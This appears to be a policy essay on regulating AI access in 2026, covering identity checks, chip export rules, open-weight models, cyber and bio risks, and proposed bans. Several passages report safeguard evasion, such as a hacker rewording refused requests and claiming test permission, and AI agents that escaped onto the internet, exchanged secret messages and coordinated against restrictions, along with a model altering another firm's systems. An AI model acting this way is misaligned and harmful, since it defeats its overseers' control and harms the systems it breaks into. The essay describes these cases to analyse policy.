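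Voluntary checks can also spread gradually. When Anthropic announced its identity checks in June, a spokesman said they would affect only a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The checks were meant to give those users a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page now also mentions checks for access to "certain capabilities" and as part of routine monitoring.

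### Customer checks in the chip trade

Under the first US plan for computing providers, proposed by the Commerce Department in January 2024, cloud companies would have reported foreign customers' training runs, as Biden's order had called for, and verified those customers' identities. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and certified their procedures to the department every year. The plan did not target American customers, but cloud companies would have had to learn enough about them to know they were American.

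Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later. The duty to report training runs depended on that order, but the identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they kept part of their legal basis. In 2026 the administration worked through chip sales instead.

On 15 January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse to license sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that the buyer will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The seller must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other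 listed places, or whose parent companies are based there. The bureau promises to confirm these certifications routinely. But the system relies on a data centre in China to police its own customers, and American officials would find it hard to see how the chips were being used there.

The January rule left a gap. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one outside China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department allowed such rentals because it did not then consider remote access an export. An interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the department collected comments, is meant to stop companies from using rentals to get around the limits on physical sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote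 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule does this without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 embargoed countries in early 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the department's old position without entirely reversing it.

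Data centre operators cannot follow the rule unless they know who ultimately owns their large customers, so the rule works as an identity check on companies. It also applies if they take on such customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider using separate computers for customers from listed countries.

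### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's highest theoretical speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Many chips can process twice as many numbers if each is half as long, so multiplying by the length gives them the same score either way.

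Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia's advertised speed is twice as high because it is based on the chip skipping many zeros, and the export measure does not count that gain. The GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, can perform about 1,676 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704.

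At these figures, reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 would take about 758 H200s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 has less than a thousandth of that computing power. Its owner also would not be running a data centre for companies from listed countries.

For an AI company, 758 chips is a modest number. At their theoretical top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than four years to reach the state laws' 10^26. Real training runs are slower. But in under two days, the same chips could perform 10^23 operations, enough to train the hypothetical start-up's dangerous biology model. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for distillation or fine-tuning without crossing the threshold, though it would struggle to train a frontier model.

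The Biden administration's rescinded AI Diffusion Rule allowed sales of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient, on the grounds that this was too small an amount to pose a significant security risk, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H200s, more than twice the November figure, although the Diffusion Rule counted chips sold, while the November figure counts computing power made available.

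A customer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between data centres. The rule counts data centres networked to share work as one, so renting 500 H200s at each of two linked sites would cross the threshold. But if the customer rented 500 H200s from each of two unrelated operators, each operator would provide about 7,900,000 TPP, and apparently neither would need a licence.

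### What monitoring can catch

The best argument for monitoring is that the provider of a closed model can see misuse as it happens. A regulator testing a model has to guess how people will use it in an attack, whereas a provider can read the actual requests, notice a pattern across several accounts and stop the attack before it is finished. Most customers never need to show an identity document, and specialists who verify their identity can do work that the provider would otherwise have to forbid to everyone. A government that wanted to protect ordinary users from heavy restrictions could reasonably prefer monitoring and verification to delaying a model's release for everyone.

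There is some evidence that monitoring works. Anthropic and OpenAI say they caught Chinese laboratories distilling their models, broadly by watching accounts for suspicious patterns of use. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter critical of identity checks, relays this from a *Scientific American* article, along with one researcher's worry that catching cleverer attempts would require invading everyone's privacy. But the companies have publicly reported only their successes, and the attempts they missed are unknown.

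Neither company's programme documents give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The closest figures come from early 2025, when Anthropic reported on classifiers trained to block questions about dangerous weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. These figures do not show how well a company can identify malicious customers.

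Dangerous customers are hard to identify because they are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Closing every flagged account would be very unfair, which is a good reason to let flagged users appeal. Checking passports helps only a little, because proof of identity doesn't reveal what someone intends.

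Security researchers already run into false alarms. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request as a violation of the company's usage policy. Anthropic approved Helton for its verification programme a few days later. That delay is tolerable for a research project but long during an attack. Anthropic warns that it may still block some permitted work by approved members while it tries to reduce false positives.

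### Privacy, governments and nationality

Identity checks make a provider's logs more sensitive. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a log under an email address offers some anonymity. If the provider can match that address to a passport and a face scan, a leak would do much more harm. Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm identity and does not train its models on it. SC Media reports that some users still object to Persona, partly because of how long it keeps data and partly because Peter Thiel has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

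Legal obligations can also override a company's promises. Anthropic discloses identity data in response to valid legal process, so a government may be able to learn who wrote a conversation as well as what it contained. A company also can't always delete records on its own schedule. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. If a government required providers to keep logs to catch hackers, those logs would also be available for every later investigation, including those unrelated to hacking.

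OpenAI presents its programme as a way to avoid arbitrary decisions about who may defend themselves, and it hopes to rely on objective criteria and automated checks. Clear criteria would improve on private judgement, but the company still writes them, and a tester who loses access cannot appeal to a regulator. Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms may deter frauds, but they also exclude a capable firm that opened six months ago.

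Nationality is an especially blunt criterion. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected developers to need an identity document from a permitted country. Under a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic bars organisations that are based in regions it does not support or controlled by people or organisations there. A software company in Berlin could lose access because its majority owner lives in Shanghai, even if all its staff are German and its work is harmless. But better identity checks could also protect access. In June, Anthropic shut out all its customers partly because it could not quickly tell Americans from foreigners.

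### Attackers who go elsewhere

Monitoring applies only to people who use monitored services. When ChatGPT began asking some users for documents and selfies in June, one commenter suggested switching to a local model, according to 新智元. Most people who complain online will probably stay, since the leading closed models are better and easier to use. People planning a crime have more reason to leave, so checks could drive away the users providers most want to watch. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

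The September 2026 raids on South Korean banks show how an attacker can combine the two. According to Avis, the security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker broke into the banks' systems with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese hacking tool, and also used commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. He took data on about 68,000 people from seven financial firms. CrowdStrike traced him because he had left his files, including his AI conversations, open on the internet. It believes with moderate confidence that he may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, in southern China.

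A verified document behind the Claude account might have given investigators a name with more than moderate confidence, so Avis goes too far in concluding that an identity register would have done no better. But if CrowdStrike is right about the attacker's location, he was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, so one of its existing checks had already failed. He had also asked an AI assistant to write a CV presenting him as a security researcher and listing the results of his attacks. Stricter checks might have kept him off Claude Code, but he would still have had ARTEX.

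## The case for leaving models free and punishing misuse

Many companies and policy groups think governments should accept that attackers, like the one who raided South Korea's banks, will find capable AI tools somewhere. They want governments to let developers publish models without permission, punish people who use them to cause harm, and focus on securing the systems that attackers target.

This approach applies to every individual, but mostly through duties people already have. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whether the hacker uses a company's chatbot, a model on a laptop or no AI at all. Nobody would have to register a model or write impact assessments like those Texas's HB 1709 would have required from employers.

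### The July 2026 letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. American technology companies published an open letter on 24 July, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese models. Microsoft organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft had both shared it.

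Nvidia published the first version with 25 signatories, including Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. The total reached 235 by 2 August and passed 270 before Microsoft closed the list. Anthropic did not sign.

The final text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with an economic case. Start-ups and universities can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. The signatories expect this to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application developers. Customers can also keep their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one provider. Anthropic's customers had seen the risk of such dependence in June, when they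 lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also think outside researchers will find and fix more weaknesses in a model they can examine. If the country relied on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company could affect many users.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections based on demonstrated harms. But their letter does not mention biological weapons or propose new penalties for misuse. Three days later, Nvidia and its partners launched an alliance to build open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls for "clear rules against malicious misuse"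 and rigorous evaluation, but does not specify the rules.

Many of the letter's signatories have a financial interest in open weights. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models they alone control. OpenAI also signed, which doesn't fit this pattern, though signing a letter requires little of a company.

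The economic case also has critics. Dean Ball, who co-authored the proposal for entity-based regulation and now works at OpenAI, argued after Kimi K3 appeared that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) responds that Linux reproduced many functions of Windows for free, yet became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Stout also argues that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers switch, the extra capability was not worth the price.

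That reply assumes the free model's developer competed fairly. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, using access designed to evade detection. Stout treats this as a failure to secure a paid service, which the company selling access is best placed to prevent. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout therefore wants closed-model companies to watch their customers closely, though he opposes controls on the models themselves.

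### Objections to asking permission

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), Daniel Castro compares AI models to software, publishing and speech. He notes that American law punishes fraud, defamation and incitement after the fact and generally does not require anyone to submit a text for approval first. Whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech is a separate legal question. The comparison is limited as a guide to policy because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas a book can only explain how to commit a crime.

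Castro also warns of delay. The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often replace their models within months. A review that long would be unworkable for AI, but the leading American proposals do not involve one. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would let most releases go ahead without prior approval.

In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti recalls that in the early 1990s the US government tried to classify encryption as a military technology and stop Americans from "exporting" it over the internet. Encryption now protects ordinary shopping and banking, so the precedent shows that a security rule can obstruct a tool the public later depends on. But encryption mostly protects information, while a capable model can be used directly to attack as well as defend.

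Several of these writers worry more about the power that controls would give officials. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Londoño (2026) makes a similar argument in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño argues that officials who can choose between export controls and a supply-chain designation, under no published standard, can punish almost any AI company they dislike, which also hurts businesses that rely on the company's models.

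Londoño considers formal pre-approval deeply flawed, but he thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse, because a formal one would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulator's power. Conner, who calls the present system de facto licensing, asks for something similar.

Opponents also fear that controls would entrench a few companies. Stout predicts that a ban on open-weight models would legally protect a small group of American firms from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if a handful of closed providers dominated the market, they could capture their regulators and keep newcomers out. Brookings has no single position, however. Another of its commentaries, Beier and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law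 on AI governance* (2026), calls for swift legislation.

The events of June support the argument about official power, since one letter to one company cut off customers around the world. The claim that open weights spread power is weaker. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so everyone else depends on some of them continuing to publish their weights, and the most capable open-weight models of 2026 have come from China. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, itself a defence of open models, notes that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced ones. Under such limits, users would keep the models they have already downloaded but might not get the next generation.

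### How a rule for developers reaches individuals

Almost everyone who runs a model at home downloaded weights that a company chose to publish. A rule that discourages companies from publishing weights can therefore deprive these users of new models, even if it applies only to companies.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, for five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would have to pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by any use of the model or by any model derived from it. The bill exempts end users, universities and companies that supply infrastructure, so a person running a model on a gaming PC would have no new duties.

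Consider a hypothetical company that gives its model's weights away and earns nothing from downloads. If it estimates a one in 500 chance that somebody will use a modified copy to cause a $20 billion catastrophe within five years, its expected liability is $40 million. The company cannot monitor users or repair their copies, so the surest way to avoid that cost is to keep the weights private. A closed developer would also be liable, but it could monitor its customers and charge them enough to cover the risk.

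Supporters of liability could reply that the bill is working as intended. If the estimate is honest, publication imposes $40 million of expected harm on other people, which the company should take into account. A weaker model would carry little liability and could remain free. The effect on individuals would therefore depend on how capable a model has to be before its developer fears a catastrophe, and on how cautious the developer's lawyers and insurers are.

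Petti presents Amodei's call for mandatory testing as part of a campaign against the freedom to run open-weight models. Petti says the requirement would cover "any model", but Amodei limited it to sufficiently capable ones and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The disagreement is about the most capable open-weight models, which a strict evaluator might refuse to pass. If one did, home users would keep their existing copies but fall further behind the frontier each year.

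### Do open weights help defenders or attackers?

The letter's signatories expect wide access to strengthen defence. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agreed with them about access, competition and customer control. But he denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

The signatories' best example is Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the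 model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Closed weights did not prevent the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

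Verified access could solve part of this problem. Anthropic's lowest tier now covers incident response, with a target of two days for a decision, which is too slow for a company that applies during an attack but adequate for one that has applied beforehand. Verified access would not keep the data in-house, which only a locally run model can do. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open-weight model, but weaker evidence that developers should publish every new frontier model immediately, because GLM-5.2 was capable enough despite being months behind the frontier.

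Defenders have also benefited from closed release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The R Street Institute objects that restricting the model did not keep its abilities contained. Within weeks, two security firms achieved comparable results on the same software by coordinating several older open-weight models. This doesn't prove that the older models were equally capable, because it may be easier to search software in which Mythos is already known to have found flaws.

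A restricted release gives defenders a head start. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Even Z.ai, which later published that model's weights, first limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

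The gap is wider for long attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows what an attacker can do with a model some months behind the leading ones. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before the corrected version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published changes to the Firefox browser and asked it to attack the version people were still using. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

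The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took 12 to 48 hours to develop each time, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site. A similar attempt against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The experiment also helped defenders, because the researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

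Evidence about real attackers is less precise. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models, CybersecAsia reports. The groups also wanted Western models but had to work harder to get past those models' safeguards, and they found Kimi K3 too expensive to use widely. TeamT5 could not always identify the model behind an attack, according to OODA Loop, and the groups may have become more active for other reasons. Still, the findings suggest that safeguards and running costs both affect which models attackers choose.

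Safeguards on closed models can fail badly too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past each by rewording the request. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

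*AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a wave of serious software flaws and hacks in October 2026 led some security experts to speak of "Black October". One of the most serious flaws was in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and could let an attacker take over the computer running a site. Researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Open weights were therefore not the only source of the trouble. But Epoch AI's experiment suggests that when defenders use a closed model to find a flaw and then publish a fix, attackers can use an open model to develop an attack from that fix.

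Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent defender of open models, had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits he is nervous. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the Firefox attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page. But he now doubts that "fine" describes the expensive changes the software industry will have to make.

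For software, this evidence supports both Amodei's claim that openness doesn't necessarily favour defenders and the signatories' claim that defenders would be worse off without capable open models. Giving defenders a few months with a new model before anyone publishes comparable weights would address both concerns, but American rules can't make Chinese developers wait.

Amodei gives biology as an example of a field that may favour attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. This shows that its safeguards are weaker, but it doesn't show that its answers would enable an attack. Almost all the cases that defenders of open weights rely on concern software, so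 they offer little reassurance about biology.

### When punishment comes too late

Punishment works best when the harm is limited and the offender can be found. A court can make a fraudster repay a victim, but no sentence or damages could make up for an epidemic. Prison may also fail to deter an attacker who expects to die or who works for a foreign government.

The law can sometimes punish misuse before it causes harm. In the United States, it is already a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, so police can arrest someone who is still preparing an attack. But they have to find out about it first, and a model running at home sends no record of its use to any company. Investigators learned the name and location of the hacker in Addis Ababa because he had edited his CV on a computer he was using for attacks. The suspect in the South Korean bank raids had also left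 his files exposed. A more careful attacker might not be identified.

Opponents of access controls therefore put much of their effort into protecting the targets of attacks. Castro argues that the deeper problem is insecure software, which criminals exploited long before AI. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. In the essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Saxe considers open-weight models a serious danger but still wants less emphasis on denying attackers access to them.

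Faster patching is the clearest example. Suppose a developer publishes a fix seven days before it reaches users, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into a working attack. The attacker then has five days to use it. If the developer cut the delay to one day, the fix would reach users before the attack was ready. Epoch AI's researchers recommend shortening this delay and publishing fixes separately for flaws that an attacker could combine.

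This protects people whichever model the attacker uses, and places no duty on anyone who runs a model at home. But it depends on thousands of organisations acting quickly. With the PHP flaw, the plan was to install the fix before announcing the problem, but the news came out more than six hours early. Many small websites have nobody who could respond in that time.

In biology, the closest equivalent is screening DNA orders. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and verify the customer's identity. A person could get detailed instructions from an unrestricted model and still be unable to buy the material. The burden would fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, who are far fewer than AI users.

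Screening DNA orders works only if nearly all suppliers, including those abroad, take part, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't. It also fails if the attacker can make the DNA without a supplier or split an order into pieces that look harmless. If Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough, screening would stop some attackers and miss others, and vaccines would still take time to reach people. Defenders can install a missed software patch the next day, so relying on safeguards outside the model is much riskier in biology than in computer security.

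## The case for bans that apply to everyone

Software patches, DNA screening and criminal penalties all fail to stop some attacks. Supporters of general bans think powerful AI could cause harm so great that even one failure would be unacceptable. They consider duties on large developers inadequate because those duties don't cover everyone else who could cause the same harm.

If an open-weight model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, one person misusing a downloaded copy would be enough to cause a catastrophe, however responsibly everyone else behaved. Loss of control raises a similar worry, because one developer that ignored the rules could build a system nobody could stop.

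To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 organisations can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 33%. If a law removed all the risk from the five largest organisations, the chance would fall only to 26%.

The result changes if the largest organisations are more dangerous, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to be, at least at first. If each of the five largest had a 6% chance and each of the others 0.2%, the same law would cut the total from 29% to 3%. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how quickly dangerous abilities spread from the leading companies to everyone else.

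Campaigners and politicians have proposed banning Chinese models, superintelligence, and open-weight models that fail a safety test. These bans would apply to very different groups of people, despite the similar language used for them.

### Outlawing open-weight models that fail a safety test

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls a ban on open models as such "a terrible idea". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants Congress to require safety reviews of both open and closed models and to outlaw any model that fails.

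The article responds to the Trump administration's August framework, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed some officials' suggestion to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" because it also helped win open models an exemption from safety review.

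MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured its system, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model to the public as a closed service. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the apparent exemption, that decision alone could excuse version 1.2 from review, even though publishing the weights would make any fault harder to correct.

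Critics often object that testing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also use distillation or fine-tuning to strip the safety features from closed models. This reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning request or close a suspicious account.

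The evaluator could better address this by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model before testing it. The model would then pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability altogether.

MacCarthy would enforce the ban mainly through download sites and cloud companies, so it would apply to them as well as to developers. He does not say whether keeping a copy at home would be a crime. He compares the ban to laws on guns, copyright and child sexual abuse images, but these laws treat possession differently. American law punishes possession of abuse images, while copyright law mainly restricts copying and distribution. If Congress made possession a crime, a person who had lawfully downloaded a model might have to delete it if it failed a later test.

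MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres and developers. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China, and thinks it would have more leverage if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market. The threat of losing that market would matter more to a Chinese company that sells access to its models than to one that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States.

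### Barring Chinese models

A ban on Chinese models would apply to a model because of who made it, regardless of its test results. The idea gained support in July 2026 during the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the administration has apparently not imposed one.

Congress had started earlier, on 29 April, when two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into the growing use of Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers. The chairmen first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. By the end of July they were examining models in consumer platforms, business software and systems that hold sensitive personal or commercial information,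 according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Garbarino also told CNBC, in remarks reposted on Slashdot, that it was "highly alarming" that a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly match leading American ones at some cybersecurity tasks.

The House chairmen published their report on 20 November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. They acknowledged that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, which explains why the chairmen want American alternatives.

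These recommendations are much narrower than a ban covering all American companies. They would bind federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure. A freelance programmer on a federal contract might have to stop using a Chinese model for that work, but could presumably still use it for a personal project. Airbnb could keep using Chinese models to serve travelers. A contractor might have trouble complying if it bought software from a supplier that used a Chinese model without making this clear.

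A broader ban on any business use would have forced Hugging Face to find a substitute for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 while it was dealing with the break-in in July.

The narrow ban could reduce risk even if it didn't stop every copy. If a contractor sends documents to a service in China, the provider can read them. Running the model on the contractor's own servers avoids that problem, but the model could still contain a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. Keeping it out of a power company's systems would reduce the risk to that company even if millions of other people used it.

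Beijing could cut off some of the supply itself. The R Street Institute noted that the Chinese government appears to be considering limits on overseas access. Even then, American companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, so the concern about hidden flaws would remain.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed banning it (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

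Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September 2026. They had announced it three weeks earlier, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes activity that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice: more than 1,000 of its agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions.

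The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also say that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have not taken meaningful steps to keep their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing work if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later said they would stop development in similar circumstances. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who support the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

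The bill combines several rules, which differ in whom they bind.

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Every person and company |
| Ban on precursors | Systems that show any one of six listed traits | Every person and company |
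| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | In practice, large developers |
| Charters, once the pause ends | Building or selling advanced AI | Companies |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a pause that would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This is a true licensing system, stricter than Anthropic's framework or the FRONTIER Act.

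People who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that a government forces a company to dissolve.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed before the sponsors introduced the bill. The summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill requires a system to exceed human performance in most areas. But "human cognitive performance" could refer to an average person or to the best expert in each field. Today's leading models are much closer to exceeding the average person than the best experts, so the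 interpretation could determine whether the permanent ban applied immediately.

### Would the bill criminalise existing AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the bill because of its ban on precursors. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The list includes the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

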